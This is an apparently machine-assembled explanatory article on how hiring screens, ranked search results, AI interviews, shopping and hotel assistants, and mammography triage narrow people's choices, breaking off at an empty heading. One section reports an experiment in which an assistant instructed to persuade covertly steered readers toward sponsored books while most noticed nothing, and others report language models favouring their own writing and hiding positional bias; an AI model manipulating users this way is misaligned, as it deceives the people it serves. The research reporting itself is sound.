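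The comparison is weaker than it looks because the economists had designed the fictitious applicants to be equally appealing apart from traits such as race, sex and age. Even employers who agreed on what makes a good worker would have had little reason to prefer one applicant over another, so their decisions would have looked unrelated. It would be better to follow real applicants who apply to several employers that use different vendors, or none.

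### Running the models again

Applicants who failed everywhere might have applied for the wrong jobs. To test this, Bommasani and colleagues drew 1,000 applicants at random and asked pymetrics to score them with 495 of its models, including models for jobs they had never applied for. This produced about 465,000 recommendations for 939 of the applicants.

Nobody could do this with hiring managers. At two minutes per decision, it would take about 15,500 hours, or roughly eight years of full-time work. The managers would get tired, remember earlier applicants, know that no real job was at stake and sometimes contradict themselves. A model's score depends only on its fixed settings and the stored record of play, so running it again gives the result the applicant would have received. Rerunning a model does require the old software to still work, and the researchers lost 61 of their 1,000 applicants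 because pymetrics had changed its systems over the years.

Every one of the 939 people received a recommendation from at least one model, and the least successful person received one from 52 of the 495 models. Someone with that record who applied to ten of the positions at random would still have about a one in three chance of failing at all ten. With 25 applications, the chance of failing at all of them would be about 6%.

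Since nobody applies for every kind of job, the researchers also ran a more realistic version. For each person, they considered only models that had screened someone with an application in common with that person. This raised the average number of models per person from 1.2 to 145. They then drew models at random from each person's set. It took 25 applications to bring the share of people with no recommendation below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the models' decisions had been unrelated. Because the computer chose the applications, applicants' persistence can't explain this gap. The models' decisions may still have matched because of real differences between people.

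An employer could replay its screening by running all 2,404 applicants for a position through a second model, or through the original with a different cut-off. Like the comparison of two shortlists described earlier, this shows how two filters treat the same people, which a randomised trial cannot. If the employer hires only recommended applicants and the second model did not recommend the person it hired, that model would certainly have changed the outcome. If both models recommended that person, the employer would only have to judge whether it preferred someone whom only the second model recommended.

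### Whether "do not recommend" meant rejection

The figures of 1,005 unseen applicants and 4% who failed everywhere both assume that "do not recommend" meant rejection. Bommasani and colleagues make this assumption because nobody can read 2,404 applications by hand. They cite a report on hiring software in general, whose co-author Joe Fuller told WorkingNation that filters remove many nearly qualified people without any human assessment. The assumption is plausible for the largest positions. But 2,404 is an average, which a few very large recruitment drives may have raised well above what a typical position received, and a recruiter with 80 applications could look at all of them.

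The researchers write in their notes that some clients divided the recommended group into "recommend" and "highly recommend", and that others used five tiers. They say this doesn't affect their results, because they are mainly interested in the people at the bottom. That is true if employers discarded only the bottom group. But an employer that interviewed only "highly recommended" applicants, typically those above the 70th percentile, would also have turned down many people whom the study counts as successful. If the five tiers were equal fifths of the scale, the study's cut-off of 0.5 would fall in the middle of the third tier and wouldn't match any division the recruiter saw. Frida Polli, who ran pymetrics, told SHRM, an association of personnel managers, that each company used the results differently.

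Recruiters also sometimes choose people with low scores. Bommasani and colleagues cite *Does fair ranking lead to fair recruitment outcomes?* (Fabris, Rus and colleagues, 2025) as evidence that applicants ranked in the bottom half can be shortlisted between 18% and 31% of the time in smaller pools. NBER's *Testing versus Manager Discretion in Hiring* reports that managers who used a different job test frequently passed over the highest-rated candidates. But many of those managers may have hired from the middle group, so this is weak evidence of how they treated the lowest-rated candidates.

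The assumption matters much more for repeated rejection than for a single position. If recruiters shortlisted 18% of the people the model did not recommend, the number excluded from an average position would fall from 1,005 to about 824. But a person with ten negative results would have ten chances to be shortlisted anyway, and would be rejected from all ten positions only 14% of the time. The share of ten-position applicants rejected everywhere would then fall from 4% to about 0.5%. If recruiters shortlisted 31%, it would fall to about 0.1%. The drop would be smaller if recruiters kept shortlisting the same people, such as those with an impressive CV or a friend at the company.

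## Experiments on who is hired from a shortlist

The pymetrics data include the models' recommendations but not the employers' hiring decisions. To measure how much a changed shortlist affects who is hired, researchers have to study the manager as well as the algorithm. Parasurama and Ipeirotis (2025), in *Algorithmic Hiring and Diversity*, did this for one common change, a rule that the shortlist must contain as many women as men. American employers who want to hire more women tend to change the shortlist because US law forbids quotas for hires. The study compared the same algorithm with and without the rule.

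### Why a balanced list can lead to unbalanced hires

The model gives each applicant a true quality, which shows only after hiring, a score from the algorithm and a score from the manager. The three are correlated and normally distributed. The algorithm shortlists equal numbers of top-scoring men and top-scoring women, and the manager hires every shortlisted applicant above the same threshold. In the basic version, men and women are equally good on average and neither the algorithm nor the manager is biased, so bias can't explain any imbalance among the hires.

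Suppose 70 men and 30 women apply, the men's and women's scores have the same distribution, and the algorithm shortlists 20 people. Without the rule, it takes the best fifth of each sex, or 14 men and six women. With the rule, it takes ten of each, so the women ranked seventh to tenth among the women replace four men. The manager then hires ten people from the list.

If she ranks applicants exactly as the algorithm does, she wants the best ten of the 100, who are seven men and three women. All ten are on the list with or without the rule, so she hires the same people. The four women the rule adds rank below everyone she hires. The rule would matter only if she hired more than about 14 people, because she would then run out of shortlisted men.

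If her ranking is unrelated to the algorithm's, the extra women are as likely to appeal to her as anyone else on the list, so she hires five women on average instead of three. With a correlation of 0.43 between the two rankings, about 45% of her ten hires are women. If she hires only four people, the share of women falls to about 42%, because she is less likely to reach the added women in her ranking.

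Parasurama and Ipeirotis estimated the correlation of 0.43 from records of 799,108 applications for 3,608 jobs at eight American technology companies. A typical job attracted 233 applicants, of whom 36 passed the first screening, about seven got past the first interview and two received offers. The researchers trained one program to predict the screeners' decisions from applicants' CVs and another to predict who would get past the first interview, then measured the correlation between the two programs' scores. It was higher in finance (0.49) and engineering (0.45) than in legal and public relations jobs (0.35), probably because a CV shows technical skills more clearly than social ones.

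The researchers used these estimates to simulate a balance rule for jobs where women were a minority of applicants. Women made up 31% of the applicants. Under the rule, they made up 50% of the shortlist and 41% of those who got past the first interview, so slightly more than half of the increase on the shortlist remained after the manager's choice. In engineering, the rule raised women's share of those who got past the first interview from 23% to 36%.

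No company applied the rule in this study, and the 41% depends on the model being right. Across 254 jobs, closer agreement between screeners and managers went with fewer women among the finalists, but the researchers calculated the number of women with the same model, so this is not an independent test. The correlation may also be too high, because both programs used only the CV, whereas managers also meet the applicant, and the second program predicted managers' decisions rather poorly. If managers and screeners agree less than estimated, more of the list's gender balance would carry over to the hires. The model also assumes that managers don't react to the rule, for instance by suspecting that the women on the list are there only because of it.

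The proposed remedy is an algorithm that still shortlists equal numbers of strong male and female candidates, but also predicts how the manager would score them and keeps the two groups' predicted scores close together. In simulations, this led to more women among the hires than any of the six other methods tested, with little loss of quality. However, the companies had no data on job performance, so the researchers generated the quality scores artificially.

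An algorithm that predicts the manager's choice and composes the list accordingly resembles the strategic list-maker in Barberà and Coelho's model. It can bring the two groups' scores closer by finding women the manager will like or by leaving out the men she would like most. The manager chooses freely either way, but the second method gives her a worse list by her own standards. That isn't necessarily bad for the employer. If the algorithm and the manager are each as accurate as before, the model predicts better hires when the algorithm's scores are less like the manager's, because her judgment then adds more information.

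### An AI interview before the shortlist

In the simulations, a program stands in for the manager. *Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment* (Aka, Palikot and colleagues, 2025) used real managers and real vacancies at micro1, a recruitment platform. Two of its four authors worked for micro1, which developed the interview software they tested.

The company advertised for a junior front-end engineer, someone who programs the visible part of websites, and 34,493 people applied. The researchers randomly assigned 8,957 of them to the usual process, in which a recruiter saw each CV with a score for how well its keywords matched the job. They assigned the other 25,536 to a process that began with an interview by a language model, which questioned each applicant for 30 to 40 minutes, set a short coding task and rated the applicant on the required skills for the recruiter. In each group,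 recruiters shortlisted 35 people for a hiring manager to interview.

The managers passed 19 of the 35 candidates from the AI process (54%) and 12 of the 35 from the usual one (34%). They did not see the AI reports, and did not know about the experiment or which process a candidate had come through. The AI could therefore influence which candidates they met, but could not directly influence their opinions of those candidates.

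The AI process narrowed the pool in several steps. The table assumes that recruiters chose only from applicants who met the software's pass mark.

| Stage | People remaining | Narrowing | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invited to the AI interview | 25,536 | – | – |
| Completed it | 6,403 | 2.0 bits | 19% |
| Met the pass mark | 287 | 4.5 bits | 43% |
| Shortlisted by a recruiter | 35 | 3.0 bits | 29% |
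| Passed by a hiring manager | 19 | 0.9 bits | 8% |

The first version of the paper, *Better Together* (2025), describes recruiters working from a list of those who had passed the interview. According to the later version, recruiters received all the applicants and could choose anyone, but concentrated on those who had completed and passed the interview. If the later account is right, the pass mark was formally only advisory but worked much like a filter. The 19,133 people who did not complete the interview were still in the system, but recruiters did not consider them.

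A gap of 20 percentage points between two groups of 35 could be due to chance, since shuffling the 70 finalists between the groups at random produces a gap this large about 15% of the time. Adjusting for differences such as age and CV score raises the estimated gap to 26 points, and a gap that large would appear by chance about 3% of the time.

Even if the gap is real, the AI's ratings may not fully explain it. Requiring a long interview may have removed people who were not serious about the job. The AI group also started with almost three times as many applicants for the same number of places, which the researchers estimate could account for up to 4.5 points.

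A second experiment avoids both problems. It covered four technical jobs, and all 1,108 candidates had already completed the AI interview. The researchers randomly assigned each candidate to a recruiter who saw the AI report or to one who saw only the CV and its score. Hiring managers, again unaware of the difference, passed 46% of the finalists from the first group and 29% from the second. Chance alone would produce a gap this large about 3% of the time. The recruiters with reports picked people with lower CV scores but better ratings for skill, so the extra information seems to have improved the shortlists.

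These results show that managers preferred the AI-assisted shortlists, but not that outcomes changed. The two processes handled different applicants, so nobody knows whether the AI process would have rejected the 12 people who passed through the usual one. The second experiment could have answered this more directly if both kinds of recruiter had judged the same 1,108 people. Passing the interview also doesn't mean that someone got the job or did it well, and the researchers have no data on later performance.

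The process moved much of the work to the applicants. *Better Together* estimates that applicants spent about 45 hours for each hour recruiters saved. More experienced applicants were slightly more likely to drop out. Aka and colleagues found little sign that the applicants who dropped out would have done worse in the AI interview, so requiring it probably excluded some good candidates as well as less motivated ones.

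### Following advice about visible candidates

In the second micro1 experiment, the AI advised recruiters, who could still choose any candidate assigned to them. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025, a different group from the Wilson and colleagues who audited pymetrics) tested what happens when such advice is racially biased. The researchers recruited 575 people online to screen CVs for 16 occupations, and 528 provided usable data. The comparison was the same task without recommendations.

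Each participant saw five CVs and had four minutes to pick three people to interview. Two CVs belonged to white men and two to equally qualified Black, Asian or Hispanic men, with race indicated by names and membership of student and cultural groups. The fifth belonged to someone plainly unqualified, and the researchers discarded any trial in which a participant picked him. The recommendations were simulated, and in the most biased version they favoured both men from one racial group and neither from the other.

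In every trial that counted, participants picked two men from one group and one from the other. Without recommendations, they picked two white men for high-status jobs 49% of the time. This rose to 90% when the recommendations favoured white men and fell to 9% when they favoured the other group. When the recommendations had a milder bias, based on the behaviour of real language models, participants favoured white men about as often as the recommendations did.

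Participants had to pick three of the four qualified men, so even someone who followed the advice completely had to include one man from the other group. If 90% of trials end with two men from the favoured group and 10% with one, that group gets 63% of the interview places, compared with 50% if there were no bias and a maximum of 67%. The 90% figure can therefore suggest a larger gap in interview places than the design allowed, although the advice did move the result most of the way to the maximum.

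A filter with the same bias would have had a larger effect. If participants had seen only the two recommended men, nobody from the other group could have got an interview. About one in ten participants rejected the most biased advice for high-status jobs, which they could do only because they also saw the other CVs.

University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) suggests that people may recognise the bias without being able to resist it fully. A simpler explanation for at least part of the effect is that the four qualified CVs were about equally good, so participants had little reason to prefer one and could use the recommendation to break the tie. They might have resisted more if the advice had favoured a clearly weaker candidate. They were not professional recruiters choosing their own colleagues, and few had much time to look for reasons to disagree.

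Participants who said the recommendations were poor could still be swayed by them. They were about 45 percentage points less likely to favour white candidates for high-status jobs when the recommendations were most strongly biased against white candidates. Taking a test of unconscious racial associations beforehand seemed to shift some choices by about 13 points towards candidates who did not fit the stereotype. However, none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant, and such training cannot help candidates whom the decision-maker never sees.

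### Language models that prefer their own CVs

A screening program can also favour people for how they wrote their applications. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, collected 2,245 CVs written before language models were in common use. For each CV, they had several models write a new version of the opening summary from the rest of the text. They then showed a model its own summary and the applicant's original, both describing the same person, and asked which was stronger.

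The larger models usually picked their own summaries over the human ones. After adjusting for measurable features of the writing, such as length and tone, the researchers found a bias of between 67% and 82%, which is the probability that a model picks its own summary minus the probability that it picks the human one. OpenAI's GPT-4o had a bias of 82%, meaning it would pick its own summary 91% of the time and the human one 9% of the time. Three of the models also tended to pick their own summaries when human judges had preferred the originals.

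Part of the bias against human writing may be a preference for the style that language models share, so "self-preference" may not be quite the right name. GPT-4o preferred summaries by DeepSeek-V3 to its own, and LLaMA 3.3 showed little preference for its own summaries over those of other models. The strength of the bias varied a good deal between the models in the study, which have since been superseded.

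To estimate the effect on shortlists, Xu and colleagues took five people at a time and entered each twice, once with the original summary and once with a summary written by the model. The model had to choose four finalists from the ten entries, so an unbiased model would pick two with each kind of summary on average. Across 24 occupations, entries with AI-written summaries were between 23% and 60% more likely to make the list, with the largest gaps in fields such as sales and accounting. Taken literally, 60% more likely means that these entries would take about 2.5 of the four places instead of two. But the paper elsewhere uses "more likely" for a difference between two percentages, and in that sense they would take more than three.

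The simulation stops at the shortlist, but Parasurama and Ipeirotis's model gives some indication of how a manager would choose from it. In their model, the women whom a balance rule adds to a shortlist score lower on traits that the manager may also value, so the manager tends to undo part of the change. By contrast, applicants who gain from the style of their summary are no worse than those they displace. A manager who doesn't care about style has no reason to prefer the displaced applicants, and wouldn't know about them anyway. The bias would therefore pass through to the hires in full, and if AI-assisted applicants hold an average of 2.5 of the four places, they will get about 62% of the jobs.

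The advantage would shrink if all applicants used the same model, or if they differed so much in experience that the summary hardly mattered. Employers can also reduce it. Telling the models to ignore whether a person or an AI had written the text lowered GPT-4o's bias from 82% to 61%, and having two small models with little self-preference vote alongside it lowered the bias to 30%.

### Agreement, list length and searching beyond the list

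The effect of a shortlist on who is hired depends on how much the manager agrees with the algorithm and how many people are on the list. For a job with 233 applicants, the average in Parasurama and Ipeirotis's data, the table shows the chance that the list leaves out the person the manager would have picked from the full pool. It assumes that the manager's and the algorithm's scores are both normally distributed.

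| Length of shortlist | Unrelated rankings | Correlation of 0.43 | Correlation of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 96% | 72% | 7% |
| 36 | 85% | 42% | less than 1% |
| 117 | 50% | 10% | almost 0% |

At the estimated correlation of 0.43, the average shortlist of 36 would omit the manager's first choice about four times in ten. In the micro1 experiment, only 35 of 25,536 applicants reached a manager through the AI process. At the same correlation, a list that selective would omit a manager's first choice about nine times in ten.

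An algorithm that agrees closely with the manager has little effect on who is hired. Most of the people it leaves out are ones she would have rejected anyway, and she rejects most of the people a balance rule adds. When the algorithm and the manager disagree, the list often excludes her favourite, and the list's make-up largely determines the make-up of the hires. Disagreement therefore makes a balance rule effective, but it also makes an unwanted bias harmful.

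All of this assumes that the manager has to choose from the list. In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, Kaya and Bogers (2026) studied recruiters at Jobindex, a Danish job portal, who did not have to. Jobindex shows them 100 recommended candidates for each vacancy, but they can ignore the list or search a database of more than 180,000 CVs themselves. In 58,765 jobs between 2023 and 2025, they skipped the recommendations 37% of the time.

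Kaya and Bogers calculated the ratio of a woman's chance of being contacted by recruiters to a man's, among people in the database. A ratio of 1 means equal chances. If recruiters who looked at the list had contacted the names at the top, the ratio would have been 0.71. Among the people they actually contacted, it was 0.85, with 0.79 for those taken from the list and 0.88 for those found afterwards by searching. These ratios imply, very roughly, that only a quarter of the people contacted came from the list, so the freedom to search seems to have weakened the algorithm's influence considerably.

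When recruiters skipped the list, the ratio was 0.81, slightly less equal than when they looked at the recommendations first. Recruiters chose for each job whether to use the list, and may have skipped it more often in fields where they contact fewer women, so the list may not have caused the difference. The ratios also compare all the women in the database with all the men, qualified for the job or not, and Jobindex does not know whom the employers hired.

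Even when they searched beyond the list, recruiters did not see the whole pool. For each job, they saw an average of about 106 of the more than 180,000 CVs in the database, and a search engine chose which CVs from outside the list they saw.

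## Ranked hotel searches and ordered piles of CVs

A hotel search program can return hundreds of results for a large city, with the best matches first. It formally leaves no hotel out, so it can influence which one a traveller books only through the order of the results.

People click more on items near the top of a list for two reasons. The program puts the items it predicts they will like at the top, and people look there first and may not read further. The second effect is called *position bias*, the extra attention an item gets because of its place in the list rather than its quality. Ordinary click records can't separate the two effects.

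Suppose a site lists two hotels, and travellers have an 80% chance of looking at the first position and a 50% chance of looking at the second. Those who look at hotel A click on it 30% of the time, and those who look at hotel B click on it 20% of the time. A hotel's click rate is the chance that a traveller looks at its position multiplied by the chance that someone who looks at the hotel clicks on it.

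| Order | Clicks on A | Clicks on B |
|---|---|---|
| A first | 0.8 × 0.3 = 24% | 0.5 × 0.2 = 10% |
| B first | 0.5 × 0.3 = 15% | 0.8 × 0.2 = 16% |

If the site always lists A first, its records contain only the top row. A gets 2.4 times as many clicks as B, although it is only 1.5 times as appealing. The records would look the same if the hotels were equally appealing and travellers looked at the second place 42% as often as the first, so more data of the same kind would not show which explanation is right. A program that learns from clicks can also perpetuate its own mistakes. If it starts with B on top, B gets slightly more clicks than A and stays on top.

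Shuffling the list solves the problem. If each hotel comes first half of the time, A averages 19.5% and B 13%, which gives the true ratio of 1.5 in appeal. The first position averages 20% and the second 12.5%, so the true ratio of 1.6 in attention can be recovered too. *Learning in Position-Aware Multinomial Logit Bandits* (2026) uses a related model, in which a position effect multiplies each hotel's attraction, and estimates both the effect and the attraction from real searches for which the travel site Expedia had shown the results in random order.

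### Expedia's shuffled hotels

Those searches come from an experiment that Expedia ran between November 2012 and June 2013. Some travellers saw its usual ranking, and others saw the hotels in random order. Ursu's doctoral dissertation, *The Power of Rankings* (2016), analysed 166,036 searches, about a third of them in random order, with an average of 27 hotels on the first page. The relevant comparison is between higher and lower places in the random lists.

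In these lists, travellers were 6.2 percentage points more likely to click on a hotel in the first five places than on one below 20th place, a large gap given that the average hotel had about a 4.4% chance of a click. The advantage over hotels below 20th place shrank to 2.7 points for places six to ten and 0.8 points for places 16 to 20.

In the random lists, a hotel's position made no detectable difference to whether travellers who clicked on it went on to book it. About 7% of clicks led to a booking, and the estimated difference in that rate between the first five positions and those below 20th was almost exactly zero, with a margin of error of about half a percentage point. Under Expedia's own ranking, clicks near the top were more likely to lead to a booking because the hotels there suited travellers better. An estimate based only on those records would therefore have overstated the effect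 of position.

The order still affects bookings, because travellers rarely book a hotel they have not clicked on. Each step down the random list lowered the chance of a click by about 0.19 percentage points and the chance of a booking by about 0.012 points. Each drop is roughly 4% of the average rate, so a hotel that moves down loses bookings in about the same proportion as clicks.

The figure for all bookings is also the safer evidence. Random order makes the hotels at different list positions comparable, but not the people who click on them. Someone who clicks on the 25th hotel has read further than most and may be keener to book, which could hide an effect of position on the final decision.

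Expedia released only searches with at least one click, and included a disproportionate number that ended in a booking, so the averages of 4.4% and 7% are not typical of its visitors. Ursu argues that this does not distort the comparison between positions in the list. Like other randomised trials, the experiment can't show how many travellers would have booked a different hotel under another order.

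### Effort and the first page

Travellers might click on hotels at the top because they take a high place as a sign of quality, or because looking further is tiresome. Ursu tested this using advertisements for discounted, unnamed hotels, which Expedia often put in fifth place. The advertisement moves the hotel ranked fifth down to sixth place on the page without changing its rank. Travellers clicked less on hotels that an advertisement had pushed down, so Ursu concluded that position affects clicks through the effort of searching. This conclusion depends on travellers ignoring the advertisement when they judge how highly the site has ranked a hotel. If they judge by the place on the page, the drop in clicks could still reflect expectations about quality.

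Ursu estimated the average effect of one position at $2.64. The version published in 2018, also called *The Power of Rankings*, puts it at $1.92, so the exact figure depends on the modelling. Ranking can also help people. In Ursu's simulations, sorting hotels by their estimated appeal made travellers better off by about $29 on average, and at least 40% of this gain came from easier searching.

How far people read matters even more for hotels beyond the first page. Ursu also examined searches for Manhattan hotels on a similar site. In 67% of them, travellers considered only the first page, so the ranking worked as a filter. If 270 hotels match a search and 27 fit on the first page, the ranking does 3.3 of the 8.1 bits of narrowing needed to choose one hotel for a traveller who stops there, and none for a traveller who reads every page.

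Order should matter less when people look at everything, and one experiment offers some support for this. In *The Basic B**** Effect*, Matz, Klugescheid and colleagues (2025) had 348 people browse 150 films, books or podcasts and pick 10 to 15. Some saw the items in random order and others in an order chosen by ChatGPT. The order made almost no difference to how varied or unusual their choices were. It may still have changed which titles they picked, which these measures would not detect. Someone choosing at least 10 items also has more reason to keep looking than someone booking one hotel room.

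### A reading order for job applications

University hiring committees often read applications alphabetically or in order of arrival. AcademicTransfer, a Dutch platform for academic jobs, offers them a program called the CV Priority Sorter, which proposes a better order without removing any applicants. Mohammadi, Sparla and colleagues (2026), some of whom work for the platform, tested the program in *Prioritize, Don't Decide*.

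A committee member uploads the CVs and the job advertisement. The program tries to delete names and contact details, then sorts the CVs by how closely their text matches the advertisement. The member marks some of them as relevant or irrelevant. Once the member has marked three of each, the program trains a small model on these marks and sorts the pile again after every new mark. The program can learn the present committee's prejudices but not those of earlier committees, because it discards the model when the session ends and never trains on past hiring decisions.

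The researchers had no real applications to test the program on, so they had a language model write 300 CVs for a real assistant professorship in computer science. The CVs came in four grades of quality, and the better half counted as relevant. A committee reading in the trained program's order would reach 95% of the relevant candidates after 49% of the pile, close to the best possible figure of 47.5%. In an arbitrary order, it would have to read 95% of the pile.

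The test was too easy, however, because the language model had written longer CVs for stronger candidates. The shortest CV in the top grade was longer than any CV in the other three grades, so a program that only counted characters would have put all 75 of the best candidates first. But it would have needed 64% of the pile to reach 95% of the relevant candidates, far more than the trained program and about the same as the 63% that the CV Priority Sorter needed before anyone had marked a CV.

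Mohammadi and colleagues then generated 300 new CVs, asking for 700 to 800 words each whatever the candidate's quality. After 24 marks, the program again came close to the best possible order, reaching 95% of the relevant candidates after 48% of the pile. Without marks it needed 72%, so some of its earlier success had come from length. Length can't explain the new result, but the new CVs could also be sorted almost perfectly by counting how often each mentioned the conferences and journals named in the advertisement. Real candidates are unlikely to be so easy to tell apart.

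The 49% also leaves out some of the reading needed to train the program. If every marked CV counts as read, a committee that marks 120 CVs at random has to read 69% of the pile, slightly more than the 65% it would read without marking any. Marking saves work only up to about 80 CVs. An early version had a button that suggested the CV the model was least sure about, which made this worse. Only 22 of the first 120 suggestions were relevant, so the committee still had to find at least another 121 relevant candidates to reach 95%, and ended up reading 82% of the pile. The developers have since changed the button.

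### If the committee stops halfway

Mohammadi and colleagues argue that the program only prioritises, because the committee still reads everything and makes every decision. In their view, the worst it can do is suggest a poor order.

This is right if the committee reads everything, because the program then excludes no one. Its order can still affect which CVs are read while the committee is fresh, but so can alphabetical order. A committee that reads all 300 CVs saves no reading, though. The 49% figure describes how early it could stop, so only a committee that leaves the rest unread gets the main saving.

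If the committee stops halfway, 150 applicants become excluded cases, and the order has supplied one of the 8.2 bits needed to narrow 300 people to one. In the synthetic pile, about seven of those 150 would be relevant candidates, compared with about 75 under an arbitrary order. Stopping early is therefore much safer with the program, and so more tempting. But an arbitrary order would leave out a different 75 each time. The seven would miss out because of something in their CVs, such as unusual wording, and might miss out again at the next university that used the program.

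The effect is larger when good candidates are rarer. Half of the synthetic CVs were relevant, a high share for an academic job. When the researchers lowered the share to 10%, the program reached 95% of the relevant candidates after 16% of the pile. With 300 applications, a committee that stopped there would read 48 CVs and leave 252 unread. Counted in halvings, the ordering would account for almost a third of the narrowing from 300 applicants to one hire.

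A real committee would not know when it had found 95% of the relevant candidates, because it doesn't know how many there are. It might stop after a run of weak CVs, or once it had enough people to interview. No human readers took part in the tests, so there is no evidence on how far committees read or whether they follow the proposed order. The program keeps nothing after a session ends, which protects applicants' privacy but makes it harder to check later whether anyone opened the CVs at the bottom.

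### Assistants that show five options

Language-model assistants often show only a few options at first, which makes it easy to stop searching early. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 regular readers of e-books to choose a book from a catalogue of 5,495. Some used a search page that returned 50 books per query, ten to a page. Others talked to an assistant whose search tool returned five. In both cases, the researchers randomly designated a fifth of the books as sponsored, so a participant who ignored the promotion would choose a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

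| How sponsored books were promoted | Participants who chose one |
|---|---|
| First on each search page | 22.4% |
| First in the assistant's list | 26.8% |
| Assistant told to persuade | 61.2% |
| Assistant told to persuade, with a warning and labels | 55.5% |
| Assistant told to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% |

The difference between the first two rows could easily be due to chance, and the result for the search page is barely above 20%. Position therefore mattered much less than on Expedia, perhaps because ten books are easier to look through than 27 hotels. What the assistant wrote about the books mattered far more. Telling it to persuade raised the share of sponsored choices by 34 percentage points compared with placement alone, so the instruction changed the outcome for at least a third of participants. Only 22% of the people it tried to persuade reported noticing any bias.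 Participants were especially likely to choose a sponsored book when the assistant had expressed doubts about the others, although the researchers did not randomize whether it did so.

The experiment provides less evidence about the effect of a short list. One query to the assistant cut the catalogue from 5,495 books to five. That supplied 10.1 of the 12.4 bits needed to single out one book, compared with 6.8 bits for the search page. Participants could ask again, but a book in sixth place could not be chosen from that query. The main measure can't detect this loss because the proportion of sponsored books was the same on both lists. To measure it, the researchers could have given some participants the same assistant with a longer list.

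In *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?*, Allu and Kagan (2026) asked 362 residents of New York and New Jersey to choose from about 4,000 live events, with a chance of winning tickets. They compared a chat assistant with an ordinary filter page, both showing ten events at a time. Among chat users, 62.8% chose one of the first ten events displayed, compared with 49.0% of filter users. Chat users spent over a third of their time typing and waiting, which the researchers suggest left them with less patience for reading. Stopping early may also have been sensible, because the chat listed the closest matches first while the filter page listed events by date.

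Chat users also looked at fewer of the catalogue's three categories (music, sport, and arts and theatre), an average of 1.1 compared with 1.9 for filter users. One participant asked the chat for food events, which the catalogue did not contain. The filter page listed the categories in a menu, whereas chat users had to guess what was available, so the options they saw depended partly on their guesses. This did the most harm to people with no particular event in mind, who valued their choice about $16 less if they had used the chat instead of the filters. People looking for a specific event did about equally well with either.

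Some assistants go further, reading the list for the traveller and recommending a single option. Baig, Gillani and Ali (2026), in *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?*, had twelve language models, most of them since superseded, each recommend one of five invented hotels. The researchers randomly varied the hotels' features and the order in which they were listed. Guest ratings and price mattered most, but the models also favoured the first hotel on the list. On average, being first helped a hotel as much as a price cut of about $12 a night. For one model the advantage was about ten times the average. The models seldom gave a hotel's position as a reason for recommending it, so a traveller who read their explanations would not have learned that it mattered.

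Position bias in such programs can also change without notice. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) tested shopping agents, which choose products on a customer's behalf, and found that the positions they favoured differed widely between models. When Google replaced the preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model's bias shifted from products in the bottom row of the page to those in the top row.

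## Sorting mammograms by risk in Sweden

In most European breast screening programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram. If both find something suspicious, or if they disagree, a further discussion usually settles whether to call the woman back for tests, as *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* explains. The second reader catches cancers that the first overlooks, but radiologists are scarce and nearly all the images show no cancer. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) tested whether an algorithm could decide which images needed a second reader. It compared this approach with the existing procedure, double reading without AI.

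### One reader or two

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure in detail. Between April 2021 and December 2022, 105,934 women took part at four sites in southwest Sweden. Most were aged 40 to 74 and had come for routine screening. A computer randomly assigned each woman to one of the two procedures after the radiographer had taken her images, so the assignment could not affect how the woman or the radiographer behaved. The radiologists knew which procedure they were following. Before each session, they rolled a die to decide which group's images to read.

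In the AI group, a commercial program called Transpara scored each examination from 1 to 10. Its makers had calibrated it to put about a tenth of examinations at each score.

| Score | Radiologists reading | What the program showed them |
|---|---|---|
| 1–7 (low) | One | The score |
| 8–9 (intermediate) | One | The score and marks on suspicious areas |
| 10 (high) | Two | The score and marks on suspicious areas |
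| Standard group (no score) | Two | Nothing |

The program also flagged scores of 9.8 and above as "extra high", and radiologists were told to recall women with these scores unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. The marks were hidden at first, and readers were supposed to turn them on only after studying the images themselves. In both groups, a reader could send a difficult case to a consensus meeting, where two radiologists decided together.

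Only 7.2% of the women in the AI group scored 10. Another 0.7% had no score, mostly because the software failed, and received the standard double reading. The remaining 92% had one reader instead of the usual two.

This triage changes how much human attention each case gets. It excludes no cases, and the algorithm's selection share is zero, because a person reads every image and can recall the woman. However, the score acts as a filter for the second radiologist, who sees fewer than one in twelve of the images and cannot notice a tumour in the others.

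### More cancers from fewer readings

Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report the latest results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. They followed the women to count *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose between two screening rounds or within two years of the last one. Some were visible at screening but the readers missed them, and others grew afterwards. The table combines these results with Hernström and colleagues' earlier counts, covering 53,043 women in the AI group and 52,872 in the standard group.

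| Per 1,000 women | Standard double reading | AI-supported reading | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readings by radiologists | 2,075 | 1,155 | −920 |
| Women recalled | 19.4 | 20.9 | +1.5 |
| Cancers found at screening | 5.0 | 6.4 | +1.4 |
| False positives (recalled, no cancer) | 14.5 | 14.6 | +0.1 |
| Interval cancers | 1.76 | 1.55 | −0.21 |

Radiologists found 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the standard group, a 29% increase that is very unlikely to be due to chance. False positives were almost equal, at 772 and 765. Radiologists made 61,248 readings in the AI group, 44% fewer than the 109,692 in the standard group. These totals are higher than one or two readings per woman would give, mainly because they appear to count each consensus meeting as two more readings.

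The result for interval cancers is less certain. The researchers had decided in advance to treat the AI procedure as no worse if they could rule out an interval cancer rate more than 20% higher. The estimated rate was 12% lower, with a plausible range from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the procedure met that standard. But the 12% reduction that news reports emphasised could easily be due to chance.

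An interim analysis of the first 80,033 women found a smaller gain. Detection rates were 6.1 per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without it, a difference that just missed statistical significance, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning. The trial team concluded only that detection had not declined. Hernström and colleagues suggest that the gain may have been larger in the full trial because radiologists learned to work with the program and trusted it more. If the first 80,033 women were evenly split between the two groups, detection among the remaining women was roughly 7.2 per 1,000 with AI and 4.6 without it. But the change from the earlier period is small enough that it could also be due to chance.

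### 920 readings and 1.5 recalls

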